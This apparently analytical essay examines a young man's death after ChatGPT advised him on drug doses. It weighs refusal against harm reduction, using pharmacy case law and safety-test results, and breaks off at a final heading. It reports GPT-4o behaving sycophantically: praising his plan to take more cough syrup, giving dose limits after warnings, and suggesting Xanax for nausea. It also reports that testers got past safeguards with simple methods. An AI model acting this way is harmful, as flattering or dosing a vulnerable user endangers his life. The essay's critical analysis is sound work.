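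These results are decent evidence that a chatbot can become more helpful without becoming less safe. The human reviews are the strongest part of that evidence because they tested more than whether the models had learned OpenAI's policy. But the reviewers judged the risk of enabling harm, not the accuracy of any medical content, so a fluent warning with incorrect pharmacology could have passed. OpenAI reported no separate results for drugs, which presumably fall under illicit behaviour, and medical advice wasn't among the categories.

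OpenAI also found that the new models' failures were milder. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. It's hard to know how far this applies to drugs, because a single number in a partial answer about sedatives can be enough to hurt someone, while a partial answer about making a pathogen may be useless to an attacker.

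*ALTSTEER* (2026), by other researchers, continues this line of work. It leaves a model's refusals in place and tries to add an explanation and constructive alternatives. This might be the safer design for dosing questions, because the decision to withhold the dose isn't weighed against a helpfulness score.

### Distress and age

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, but paying users could still choose GPT-4o. In September OpenAI said it would start moving some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model whichever model the user had picked. A reasoning model has more opportunity to check a reply against the safety policy before sending it.

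This might have helped Nelson on 17 May, when a friend typing on his account asked about a possible Xanax overdose. It would probably have helped less on 31 May, because his last question was a calm, practical one about nausea, and a system designed to detect distress could easily have missed it. A check for dangerous drug combinations would have been much more likely to catch it, but OpenAI did not announce one.

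Most of the other measures were for minors. Parental controls, also introduced in September 2025, let parents link their accounts to a teenager's and adjust what ChatGPT does. Age prediction, which OpenAI began rolling out in January 2026, estimates whether someone is under 18 from how they use their account and applies stricter settings if they seem to be.

OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety-test report published with the model, describes the stricter settings. For users who may be under 18, OpenAI sets lower thresholds for several kinds of content, including age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. It also trains the model to steer teenagers who seem to need support towards parents, teachers or counsellors.

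The teenage protections would have covered Nelson, who was 19, only if the age predictor had mistaken him for a minor. The cut-off is also awkward for drugs in particular, since he was too young to buy alcohol in California. A stricter setting for users under 21 would have matched the alcohol laws better, but it would restrict many adults and wouldn't protect anyone older.

In May 2026, The Verge listed Trusted Contact among OpenAI's newer safeguards. The feature lets adults choose someone in advance for ChatGPT to involve in a crisis. Nelson could have named his mother, but he probably would not have, because he hid his drug use from her until his last month.

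### What OpenAI said about the case

In January 2026 OpenAI declined to answer SFGATE's detailed questions on the record. Spokesperson Kayla Wood called Nelson's death "a heartbreaking situation" and said OpenAI designs its models to "respond with care" to sensitive questions. Wood said this meant providing factual information, refusing harmful requests or handling them safely, and encouraging people to seek real-world support. Wood added that OpenAI was still improving how its models respond to signs of distress, with advice from clinicians.

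OpenAI also said that it prohibits ChatGPT from offering detailed guidance on illicit drug use, according to Fox News' *OpenAI faces lawsuit over murder-suicide involving ChatGPT*. This is the closest OpenAI came to addressing drugs directly, but the rule already existed, and ChatGPT had been breaking it with Nelson for months. The rule also doesn't clearly cover his last question, which wasn't plainly about illicit drugs.

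When Nelson's parents sued on 12 May, OpenAI repeated its condolences, and a spokesperson added, to Bloomberg Law, that the conversations had taken place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. OpenAI said people shouldn't use ChatGPT in place of a doctor or therapist, and that mental health experts had helped it improve replies in "sensitive and acute situations". It also told CBS News that its current safeguards identify distress, handle harmful requests safely and guide people to real-world help.

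OpenAI's point about the earlier version is true and relevant. But readers would most want to know whether the replies to Nelson had broken OpenAI's rules and what ChatGPT would now tell someone who asked the same thing, and OpenAI did not address either question. The mention of mental health experts is also a little beside the point, because although Nelson was anxious and depressed, the advice a toxicologist objected to was about pharmacology.

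### GPT-4o goes and ChatGPT Health arrives

The "earlier version" was GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after complaints about sycophancy, IBTimes UK reported. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with and please the user at the expense of accuracy or safety. Praising Nelson's plan to take more cough syrup is a clear example. OpenAI had withdrawn one especially sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 but kept the model for another ten months.

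The change most directly connected to Nelson was the retirement of the model that gave him the advice. It came eight and a half months after he died and about five weeks after SFGATE's report. OpenAI did not say in its May statements that his case had anything to do with the retirement. Retiring a model helps only if its replacement handles the same question better, which depends on how the newer models are trained and tested.

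OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, the same month as SFGATE's report. Users can link medical records and wellness apps to it and get answers tailored to their health, according to Engadget. The launch was presumably unrelated to Nelson, since such a product takes much longer than a few days to build. His parents want a court to halt ChatGPT Health.

Medical records could make some drug answers safer. If ChatGPT can see that someone takes a prescribed sedative, it can warn them about alcohol even if they don't mention the prescription. The records would have helped Nelson much less, because his main dangers that night were kratom and alcohol he had taken himself, and he had only just had his first health screening for the problem. Someone who knows that ChatGPT has their records may also assume they are complete and mention less.

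The product is in some tension with OpenAI's statement in May. A chatbot can give useful health information without replacing a doctor, but more personal answers will feel more like a doctor's, and Nelson already trusted ChatGPT more than its record justified. SFGATE pointed out that the version he used scored 32% on "realistic" health conversations and 0% on "hard" ones in OpenAI's own tests.

### How the newest models score

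OpenAI's recent system cards don't report separate results for drug questions. The closest category in the GPT-5.6 card of August 2026 is "nonviolent illicit behavior", which probably includes illegal drugs as well as crimes like fraud and theft. The larger of the two new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, avoided disallowed output in 99.7% of the test conversations, compared with 99.0% for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna and 93.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant, an earlier model.

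OpenAI chose these conversations because earlier models had handled them badly, so the scores are more impressive than they would be on ordinary questions. The test also left out the additional filters that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. But GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement over its predecessor, which scored 98.7%, wasn't statistically significant.

The larger problem is that the score only measures whether a reply avoids content OpenAI disallows. ChatGPT's flat refusal of November 2023 would pass, and so would a reply with excellent advice about which drugs never to mix. Someone who favours refusing every dosing question and someone who favours harm reduction could both be happy with 99.7%, because it doesn't show which approach the chatbot takes.

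OpenAI now also measures how often a model refuses legitimate requests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and was less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgmental caveats. Harm-reduction advocates would want both improvements, but the finding covers sensitive topics in general.

The same card describes "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. Something like it could have helped Nelson, whose drug problem appeared across 18 months of chats. OpenAI reports testing it on conversations about self-harm and violence but does not mention drug use.

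Medical scores have improved too. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well and safely models answer health questions. On its hard version, GPT-6 Astra scored 36.6 out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.1. GPT-4o's 0% on "hard" conversations apparently came from the same benchmark, but OpenAI has since started adjusting scores for answer length, so the comparison is rough. A score of 36.6 still leaves plenty of room for error on difficult questions, presumably including one about mixing three sedating drugs.

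OpenAI found that both GPT-5.6 models had a factual error rate about 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. It didn't publish a figure for medicine alone. Better accuracy also helps less with a dosing question when the chatbot doesn't know what the person has taken, because a correct fact about one drug can still lead to a dangerous answer.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.5% on a test of protections for teenagers involving age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, up from 72.5% for the model it replaced. OpenAI reported further gains in this category with GPT-6 Astra. These protections would not have covered Nelson, but the scores suggest that OpenAI can improve a model's behaviour on a fairly narrow topic once it starts measuring that behaviour.

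OpenAI hasn't done the same for adults and drugs. The October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026), added a mental health benchmark to its health section, but none for drug use. The newest card, for GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its main findings concern cybersecurity, AI research and how easily the models evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that the new models were worse at resisting attempts to get round their safety training, and adjusted where they refuse high-risk requests. It's unclear whether a question about mixing sedatives counts as high-risk.

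## The case for refusing dosing questions

The simplest response to Nelson's death would be for general chatbots to stop telling anyone how much of a drug to take. His parents' lawsuit asks for something close to this. It wants OpenAI to hard-code refusals of questions about illicit drugs rather than leave them to the model's judgement. It also asks that ChatGPT automatically end conversations during medical crises, PPC Land reported.

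Others would go further. Rob Eleveld runs the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. He told SFGATE there was "zero chance" that general-purpose models could ever be safe on health questions, because they are trained on so much false material from the internet. Imran Ahmed runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online harms. He asked "Who on earth gives that advice?" about ChatGPT's replies to Nelson's last questions, and accused OpenAI of "knowing indifference" for letting the chatbot handle drug questions unsafely.

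### What refusing could involve

The mildest form of refusal is to decline and refer the person to a professional, as ChatGPT did in November 2023. The conversation stays open, so the person can ask about something else or rephrase the question. OpenAI now says its safeguards work similarly, identifying certain high-risk prompts and directing users to professional help instead of giving detailed advice, according to ABC15's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT gave 19-year-old deadly drug advice*.

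Turner-Scott wants the chatbot to be able to end a conversation. She told CBS News that ChatGPT is "capable of stopping a conversation when it's told to", and that OpenAI "took away the programming that did that". The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, also argue that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations, noting that it already blocks requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

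Turner-Scott is surely right that OpenAI could build this, but it's less clear that OpenAI removed it. OpenAI's rule that a model should never "change or quit the conversation" applies to mental health discussions, and when the older ChatGPT refused Nelson, it didn't end the conversation; he closed the tab himself. She may mean that the older model refused to keep discussing the subject.

Her argument doesn't depend on that history, and the best evidence for it is the conversation of 17 May 2025. When Nelson's friend described a possible Xanax overdose, ChatGPT called it a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. But the conversation continued for another ten hours, during which ChatGPT advised Nelson on lowering his tolerance to Xanax and told him that Xanax could help with nausea from kratom. Two weeks later he asked about the same remedy. If ChatGPT had stopped after the emergency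 advice, it would not have suggested the remedy to him that day. He could have opened a new conversation, though, so to be effective, this policy would have to carry over between chats.

A narrower policy would refuse only minors, or only people who show signs of addiction. This appeals to people who think adults should decide for themselves. Nelson's parents argue that ChatGPT could have applied such a rule to him, since its stored notes recorded a "severe" substance use disorder. They say it should have used that note to disengage or refer him to professional services.

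Refusing dosing questions only from people with addictions would withhold safety information from those who may need it most urgently. They would also learn to hide their addiction from the chatbot. The rule also wouldn't protect inexperienced users, who have no tolerance and may not know what an overdose looks like.

### Why withhold the number

The best argument for refusing is that a chatbot can't examine anyone. It can't take a pulse, smell alcohol or count the pills left in a bottle. Craig Smolin, the San Francisco toxicologist, faulted AI for not asking follow-up questions and said it "can't pick up on verbal cues or body language either". Better training could make a text chatbot ask those questions, but it would still have to rely on the answers. On 17 May the friend reported taking a number of Xanax tablets that SFGATE called almost unbelievable, and ChatGPT had no way to check the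 number.

Later that day, Nelson, who had apparently combined kratom and Xanax, asked ChatGPT whether the mixture could blur his vision. He didn't want to hear about the dangers because he didn't want to worry. ChatGPT said that his nervous system might be depressed, but it also called the feeling normal and said it would probably pass. Smolin said he would have replied that he "can't answer the question without discussing the dangers" and that the worry was justified.

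Smolin would discuss the risk with Nelson, but he would refuse to reassure him and would never recommend a dose of Xanax to someone using kratom. His opinion strongly supports withholding doses, though it doesn't support the flat refusal of 2023.

Another argument for refusing is that it at least avoids suggesting that a safe amount exists. A dose on a medicine packet is an amount that someone has tested and judged acceptable for most people, and a number from a chatbot looks much the same, even when nobody has tested the combination. In February 2025 Nelson asked whether he could safely combine a lot of Xanax with cannabis. ChatGPT told him it wasn't safe, but after a short exchange it gave him an upper limit for the Xanax and recommended a type of cannabis. Someone reading both replies could reasonably conclude that the danger lay only in taking too much. This is presumably what Turner-Scott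 means when she says that ChatGPT gave her son a false sense of security.

People also worry about the tone of the replies. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* reported the parents' claim that ChatGPT "encouraged and normalized" dangerous drug use and acted as a "drug coach". After his centre's researchers posed as teenagers, Ahmed compared ChatGPT to a friend who always says "Chug, chug, chug, chug" in an interview for *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). "A real friend, in my experience, is someone that does say 'no'", he said. He thinks chatbots are worse than search engines on these topics because they write a plan for one person and people see them as trusted companions.

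This is a good argument against the replies Nelson got, but a weaker one against answering dosing questions at all. OpenAI could in principle train a model to give drug information without praise, playlists or affection. Those who favour refusal can reply that OpenAI tried to control the tone of GPT-4o and failed. OpenAI says its newer models are safer, but Turner-Scott replies that "the company also said the 4o model was safe". An outsider can also check much more easily whether a chatbot stated a dose than whether a careful-sounding answer about three drugs was correct.

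A chatbot would also harm far more people than a doctor with the same error rate, because it answers far more people. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health. If one in a thousand of them asked how much of a recreational drug to take, and ChatGPT recommended a dangerous dose to 1% of those, it would give 400 dangerous answers a day, or about 146,000 a year. Both rates are invented for illustration.

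Most people who got a dangerous answer would probably survive or ignore it, but with so many users, even a small share harmed would be a lot of people. Likewise, if chatbots refuse, even a small share of users turning to a worse source would be a lot of people. The number of users therefore makes it more important to choose the right policy, but doesn't show which policy is right.

The last argument is that chatbots have no licence to give medical advice. Matthew Bergman, one of the parents' lawyers, said in Tech Justice Law's press release that ChatGPT gave medical advice with "no license, no training, and no moral compass to do no harm". Angus Scott likewise objects that it acted as a doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a later lawsuit with a similar complaint. Whatever the courts decide, a licence shows that an adviser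 has been trained, and a regulator can revoke it after a bad mistake.

The argument applies best to advice about one person's body, such as whether Nelson should take Xanax that night. It doesn't apply to general facts, which leaflets and drug charities routinely give the public. A licensed doctor would also rarely tell a patient how much of a drug to take for fun, so telling someone to "ask a doctor" often leaves them without an answer.

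### How ChatGPT answered simulated teenagers

The best-known evidence that ChatGPT was failing to refuse is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025), which came out about two months after Nelson died. Its results come from GPT-4o, the model Nelson had been using, which OpenAI has since retired.

The researchers first opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. One, "Brad", was curious about alcohol and drugs and wanted to impress his friends. The others had problems with self-harm and eating. For each one, the researchers worked through 20 prepared prompts in up to two hours and followed some of ChatGPT's suggestions for continuing.

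Within 2 minutes, ChatGPT gave Brad a plan for getting drunk, based on his weight. Within 12 minutes it advised him on amounts for mixing ecstasy with alcohol, and within 19 it wrote a timed party plan that combined several illegal drugs. O'Brien and Ortutay, who reviewed more than three hours of the conversations for the Associated Press, found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then gave a detailed, personal plan for it. ChatGPT followed the same pattern in Nelson's last conversation.

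The researchers then sent each of the 60 prompts to GPT-4o 20 times through OpenAI's API, which gives programmers direct access to the model. They marked a reply as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. They judged 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) harmful, including 198 of the 400 replies to prompts about drugs and alcohol.

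It would be easy to read too much into these percentages:

- The 1,200 prompts didn't go through the teenagers' accounts, so 53% isn't the rate at which ChatGPT gave harmful answers to users it had been told were 13.
- Only one of the 20 drug prompts directly asked for an amount, and that was about alcohol. Others asked what "legal highs" are, or whether steroids make people taller.
- The definition of harm was broad. A list of drugs that "make you feel happy" counted, and a harm-reduction worker might have marked some of the replies differently.
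- The prompts were all on worrying subjects. A model that refused everything would have had a perfect score.

The individual conversations are more persuasive than the percentages. The party plan, for example, is harmful by any plausible definition, whatever the age of the person asking.

The centre repeated the exercise with GPT-5 in October 2025. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts and GPT-4o to 52, Quinn reported in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. The centre concluded that safe completions were worse than the older refusals at preventing unsafe answers, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). OpenAI had reported the opposite from its own, much larger tests.

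A difference of 11 answers in 120 could easily be chance. GPT-4o's rate had fallen from 53% in the centre's first test to 43% in this one, a change about as large as the gap between the two models. GPT-5 encouraged the user to keep talking in 99% of its replies, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, a difference that is harder to dismiss as chance. For someone who wants chatbots to end conversations about drugs, GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o in this respect.

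Newer tests are relevant to the idea of refusing only minors. OpenAI announced a separate mode, ChatGPT for Teens, in August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s after testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Some protections held, such as refusing explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed or got worse.

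In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate published another test with simulated children, mainly about self-harm, suicide and emotional dependence. It judged 41% of ChatGPT's replies harmful, and 82% when the researchers used simple methods to get around the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). Neither test gives a failure rate for drug doses, but both suggest that OpenAI can't yet be relied on to treat teenagers differently from adults. Anyone who thinks chatbots must refuse teenagers therefore has a reason to want them to refuse everyone.

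These tests are also awkward for supporters of refusal. In the centre's original GPT-4o study and its November 2026 test, the researchers easily got past ChatGPT's safeguards, so refusing might stop only the people who give up after one try. The centre replies that firmer refusals are possible. Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026) reports that the centre's researchers also asked ten chatbots for help planning violent attacks, and Anthropic's Claude refused most of the questions. This shows that a company can build a chatbot that mostly refuses. But questions about planning an attack have few innocent explanations, so refusing them does much less harm than refusing questions about drugs.

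### Nelson's first question and his last

When Nelson asked ChatGPT in 2023 how much kratom would get him high, he got the reply that the mildest refusal policy would have produced. Ending the conversation would have changed little, since he left after 11 seconds. A rule limited to minors or people with signs of addiction would have let ChatGPT answer, because he was 18 and apparently hadn't told it about a drug problem. A rule limited to illegal drugs would also have let it answer in most of the country, where kratom was legal.

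A supporter of refusal can still defend withholding the amount. Nelson said he wanted a number to avoid overdosing, but ChatGPT didn't know how strong his kratom was or what else he might take with it. Any number would also have taught him that he could get doses from ChatGPT. He learned that later anyway, and a refusal that gives way after a few months protects very little. When Scripps News asked about the case, OpenAI pointed to the early refusal and acknowledged that further prompts eventually got the information out of ChatGPT.

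The case for refusing is stronger for his last question, whether a little Xanax would relieve his nausea. He had already told ChatGPT that he had taken a large amount of kratom, and its notes recorded his addiction. Every version of the policy except the one for minors would have made ChatGPT withhold the dose of Xanax, as long as it covered kratom and prescription drugs as well as illegal ones. But a chatbot that only referred him to a doctor or ended the conversation would have left him alone, still nauseated and with the pills.

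### When someone has already taken the drug

The most serious objection to refusing is that some people ask after they have taken a drug, when it is too late to decide against it. They may already be in danger, may be too intoxicated to look for help elsewhere, and may be asking a chatbot because they don't want to wake their parents. If it refuses, they could die without getting help.

Supporters of refusal can answer that a chatbot can decline to give a dose and still give emergency advice. Without giving a dose or helping Nelson get high, ChatGPT could have told him not to take the Xanax or anything else that would sedate him, and to wake someone in the house. It could have told him to call 911 if he became very drowsy or had trouble breathing, and otherwise to call a poison centre, which in the US is open 24 hours a day.

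It is hard for a chatbot to tell when a user needs emergency advice. Nelson described nausea, not an emergency. His parents' complaint cites a study in which ChatGPT missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies it was shown, so a policy of adding emergency advice only when the model detects a crisis would often fail. It would be safer to attach the same short emergency instructions to every refused dosing question. People who ask often would probably stop reading them, but they might still help someone asking for the first time.

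Turner-Scott's proposal needs the same care. If ChatGPT ends a conversation during a medical crisis, it should stop discussing what to take next but keep the emergency instructions on the screen and still let the person ask how to help someone who has stopped breathing.

A general ban like this is close to targeted refusal, but the two policies differ in ordinary cases. Under the ban, ChatGPT would not give a dose even to a healthy adult asking about a single legal drug. It would explain what to do if something went wrong, but not how to take the drug more safely.

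## The case for harm-reduction information with firm warnings

Supporters of harm reduction want chatbots to tell people who are going to take a drug anyway how to lower the risk of an accident.

Supporters argue that people who ask about a drug have often already decided to use it. If so, refusing to answer doesn't stop them and only leaves them less informed. Nelson's first message fits this argument. He asked how much kratom to take, not whether to take it, and said he was asking because he feared an overdose.

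Some people who ask about doses are only curious, and a friendly answer might lead a few of them to try a drug. So the supporters' case also depends on safety information protecting more people than it tempts. They cite the record of needle exchanges and naloxone programmes, though neither is much like a chatbot.

Supporters of harm reduction can make this case without defending the replies Nelson got. Any serious version of harm reduction involves withholding some answers, and much of the debate is about which ones.

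### What doctors may tell patients

American doctors can't prescribe heroin, but they can advise a patient who uses it on how to avoid an overdose. In April 2026 Julia Etkin, a bioethics student at Harvard Medical School, and Vincent Joralemon, who directs a life sciences law centre at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a comparable rule for chatbots in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*.

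Etkin and Joralemon note that the American Society of Addiction Medicine recommends "education and counseling on safer drug use". Courts have also required doctors to warn patients about dangerous interactions, including interactions with illegal drugs the patient already takes. Etkin and Joralemon conclude that good medical care may require a doctor to teach overdose prevention, and they call a chatbot's blanket refusal to discuss drug interactions "an abdication".

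Etkin and Joralemon distinguish harm reduction from instruction. They count explaining how to test a drug for fentanyl, a very strong opioid that often contaminates other drugs, as harm reduction, and explaining how to make methamphetamine as instruction. Most people would accept both examples, but dosing questions fall somewhere between them. Etkin and Joralemon want developers to train models to distinguish people seeking safety from people who want help using or making drugs, but Nelson was seeking a strong high and trying not to overdose in the same message.

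Their one dosing example is about the law. Advice on how much psilocybin (the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms) to take might support legal therapy in Portland, Oregon, but a federal crime in Boise, Idaho. This is a real legal problem for a company, but the drug has the same physical effects in both cities.

Etkin and Joralemon also want chatbots to refer people to addiction specialists and harm-reduction services, so that the chatbot isn't their only source of advice. This is sensible as long as the chatbot also answers the question, since Nelson already had a number to call on his last night.

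### Four pharmacy cases

A legal argument made since Nelson's death goes further. The argument is that chatbots should have duties similar to those American courts have worked out over decades for pharmacists who give people drug information. It relies mainly on four cases.

The earliest is the Pennsylvania Superior Court's *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986). A doctor had prescribed Patricia Riff a migraine drug to use every four hours, without stating a maximum. The pharmacy copied only this onto the label. She followed it through several long headaches, went far over the safe limit and suffered permanent damage to one foot. The court held that the pharmacist should have warned her or called the doctor, rejecting the pharmacy's view that it was little more than a warehouse for drugs. By analogy, a chatbot should fill dangerous gaps in what a user says they know.

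*Riff* counts slightly against the view that a chatbot should never mention an amount, because the missing safety information in that case was a number. But that number was in standard reference books that Pennsylvania required every pharmacist to keep, while Nelson's last question had no such answer to look up.

Heidi Happel had told a Wal-Mart pharmacy on about six visits that she was allergic to aspirin and other common painkillers. The pharmacy still sold her Toradol, which people with an aspirin allergy must not take, and she went into anaphylactic shock. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy has a "narrow duty to warn" if it knows about a patient's allergy and knows that the drug is unsafe for that patient. The pharmacy could have met this duty with one phone call. Nelson's case closely parallels Happel's, since he had told ChatGPT about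 the kratom minutes before he asked about Xanax.

The Illinois judges also explained that they weren't asking pharmacists to decide whether a quantity was excessive, because that depends on the patient and takes medical skill. Passing on a warning that a patient must not take a drug at all doesn't require that skill. For dosing questions, I think this distinction is the most useful idea in the four cases. A chatbot can warn that Xanax is dangerous on top of a lot of kratom without having much information about the person, but it can't determine how much of either that person would survive.

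Wal-Mart objected that pharmacies would stop asking about allergies if asking created a duty. The court answered that customers tell a pharmacy about their allergies because they expect it to act on the information. OpenAI could make the same objection about ChatGPT's stored notes, and the same answer would apply.

Patrick McLaughlin, the customer in the Indiana Supreme Court case *Hooks SuperX, Inc. v. McLaughlin* (1994), was addicted to an opioid painkiller. He once used a 188-day supply in 62 days, and the pharmacy's computer had his whole history. The court held that a pharmacist who sees a customer refilling a dangerous drug unreasonably fast must stop refilling it until the doctor gives explicit directions. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to notice escalating use and stop assisting it.

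That is a duty to refuse, so people who favour a ban could cite *Hooks* too. But McLaughlin's doctor eventually stopped prescribing the painkiller, and shortly afterwards McLaughlin's wife found him holding a shotgun to his head. The court didn't decide whether one led to the other, but it would be reckless to cut off someone with an addiction and offer nothing else.

The last case is the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002). Robert Cottam testified that his pharmacist gave him only a short list of side effects for an antidepressant, and that it left out priapism, an erection that won't subside and needs treatment within hours. He waited about 30 hours and became permanently impotent. The court held that pharmacies generally have no duty to warn about side effects, but that if a customer could reasonably think a pharmacy's list is complete, it must be complete.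 The jury put 51% of the fault on CVS and 49% on Cottam.

ChatGPT's condition about alcohol had a similar flaw, because Nelson could have thought it was the only one. *Cottam* also gives a cautious company a reason to write less. The court agreed that a pharmacy doesn't promise a full set of warnings by using a single label, such as "Do Not Take with Alcohol", so a pharmacy that adds more detail takes on more responsibility.

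### Five principles and a line

Applied to chatbots, the pharmacy argument produces five principles:

- Refuse narrowly. The chatbot should decline to help someone escalate a dose or combine drugs that are known to be dangerous together, but keep answering other questions.
- Get the pharmacology right, including interactions, signs of overdose and safer ways of using a drug.
- Warn people without scolding them, and tell them where to get care.
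- Keep only the data that immediate safety requires.
- Be open about being an AI, and about uncertainty.

The rule about data exists because people who use illegal drugs often avoid clinics to escape judgment and records. It is hard to reconcile with *Hooks*, where the duty depended on a detailed record of one customer's behaviour. A chatbot that stores no conversations protects its users' privacy but can't detect 18 months of worsening drug use. One compromise is for the chatbot to act on whatever the user has already allowed it to save. That would have been enough in Nelson's case, since the saved notes described his drug problem.

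Supporters also distinguish information about illegal drugs from facilitation, meaning practical help with getting, making or promoting them. A chatbot could explain interactions, overdose symptoms, safer practices, test strips and naloxone. It could not name suppliers, explain how to make a drug, help someone avoid the police, encourage drug use or write individual "prescriptions" for drugs in Schedule I, the federal category for drugs with no accepted medical use. The legal support comes from *Conant v. Walters* (2002), in which a federal appeals court protected doctors who recommended marijuana to patients but did not supply it.

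Most of this is clearer than OpenAI's rules, because it doesn't penalise someone for admitting that their pills are illegal. The clause about prescriptions is less helpful, because neither Xanax nor kratom was in Schedule I when Nelson died. That clause would have allowed ChatGPT to tell him a dose of either, and only the principle about dangerous combinations would have prevented it.

### How far a chatbot resembles a pharmacist

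The Pennsylvania judges in *Riff* based the duty on the fact that pharmacists earn a degree, complete an internship, pass a state examination and hold a licence. Indiana's judges similarly wrote that customers rely on a pharmacist's expertise. Neither reason applies to ChatGPT, which is not a trained or licensed pharmacist.

Supporters can reply that reliance matters more than credentials, and Nelson did rely on the chatbot. I think that is a reason to give chatbots duties, but it doesn't show that they can carry them out, and a less qualified adviser should probably attempt less.

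A pharmacist also usually has a prescription that names the drug and its strength, written by a doctor who has at least considered the patient. ChatGPT had only Nelson's word for what he had taken.

Refusing achieves much less for a chatbot than it did in *Hooks*, which favours harm reduction. A pharmacist who refuses to fill a prescription withholds the drug, but a person whom a chatbot refuses still has the drug and only goes without the information.

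The cases are also less typical than the argument makes them seem. Karwaki (2021), in the *Baylor Law Review*, found that most courts recognise no duty on pharmacists to warn, with limited exceptions. Reed Smith's *One headcount to learned intermediary rule them all*, a law firm's 50-state survey, quotes the Arkansas Supreme Court's 2011 conclusion that most states see "no general duty to warn, counsel, or refuse to fill prescriptions". The usual reason is the *learned intermediary* doctrine, under which the doctor is responsible for warning the patient. That reason is weak for chatbots, because often no doctor is involved.

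Courts disagree about a pharmacist's duty even when drugs interact. The American Pharmacists Association's *Court rules that pharmacy information sheets fulfill duty to warn* describes a case in which the court found no special duty, although the pharmacist had contacted the dentist about the prescriptions. The Utah Supreme Court (2025) ruled the other way in a case much closer to Nelson's. A man named Jensen, who was taking the opioid oxycodone, brought in a prescription for clonazepam, a benzodiazepine like Xanax. The pharmacist overrode an on-screen warning, and Jensen died from the two drugs the next day. The court held that the learned intermediary doctrine doesn't excuse a pharmacist who knows of a risk specific to the patient.

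So the pharmacy cases are a decent model of good practice, but weak evidence that the law already requires chatbots to follow it.

### What makes a warning firm

ChatGPT warned Nelson repeatedly, so a firm warning has to be more than a caution somewhere in the reply. A warning is firm if it comes first, is specific, and isn't undercut by a dose given later in the reply.

The warning needs to come first because someone who is drunk, sick or frightened may not read much further, and could easily miss it under four paragraphs about lemon water and sleeping position.

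A specific warning names the drugs, their possible effects and what to do about them. The common-law test that the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court repeated in *Cottam* works well here. A warning must be "comprehensible to the average user" and give a fair idea of the nature and extent of the danger. "This combination is dangerous" conveys neither the nature nor the extent, so a better warning would be "Kratom and Xanax together can stop you breathing in your sleep."

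Of the conditions, ChatGPT most clearly broke the one about doses, both in February 2025 and on Nelson's last night. People can act on a specific dose more easily than on a general caution.

Some dose figures are still compatible with a firm warning. The maximum dose on a packet of painkillers strengthens the warning about overdose because the two are consistent, but telling someone not to mix two drugs and then telling them how much to mix is contradictory.

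A general medical disclaimer is no substitute for a specific warning. Etkin and Joralemon cite a finding that the share of AI responses with a medical disclaimer fell from an average of 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. The decline is worrying, but restoring the disclaimers would do little for someone in Nelson's position, because "I'm not a doctor" includes no information about his breathing.

### A different reply to Nelson's last message

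Nelson's last question, about whether a little Xanax would help with nausea from kratom, is a good test of the five principles. A chatbot that followed them would have refused to give him a dose and explained that kratom and Xanax intensify each other's effects. It would also have told him that his nausea might mean his nervous system was slowing down, in which case he needed medical attention and not another drug.

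The reply would then have warned him, without judgment, that his breathing could fail. It would have given him contact details for poison control and for SAMHSA, the federal agency for substance use and mental health. Finally, it would have reminded him that he was talking to an AI that couldn't assess his condition.

This is much better than what he got, but I can see three weaknesses:

- It doesn't ask about alcohol, which contributed to Nelson's death.
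- SAMHSA mainly helps people find treatment. That is worth offering, but it isn't what a nauseated 19-year-old needs after midnight. Poison control is.
- The explanation of how the drugs interact could easily crowd out the instruction not to take the pill.

A firmer reply would open with "Don't take the Xanax" and give the reason in one sentence. The chatbot would then ask what else he had taken and add the emergency advice that supporters of refusal would also give. The question should come after the instruction because he might stop reading or take the pill before answering. Whatever he answered, the chatbot should not give a dose.

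Most people who want chatbots to refuse dosing questions could accept this reply, because it withholds the dose, explains the danger and sends him to people who can help. The remaining disagreement is about whether the conversation should continue. A harm-reduction worker would want it to, if only to check whether he was getting drowsy. Turner-Scott wants ChatGPT to be able to end such conversations, which is understandable after the ten-hour exchange of 17 May.

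### The first question

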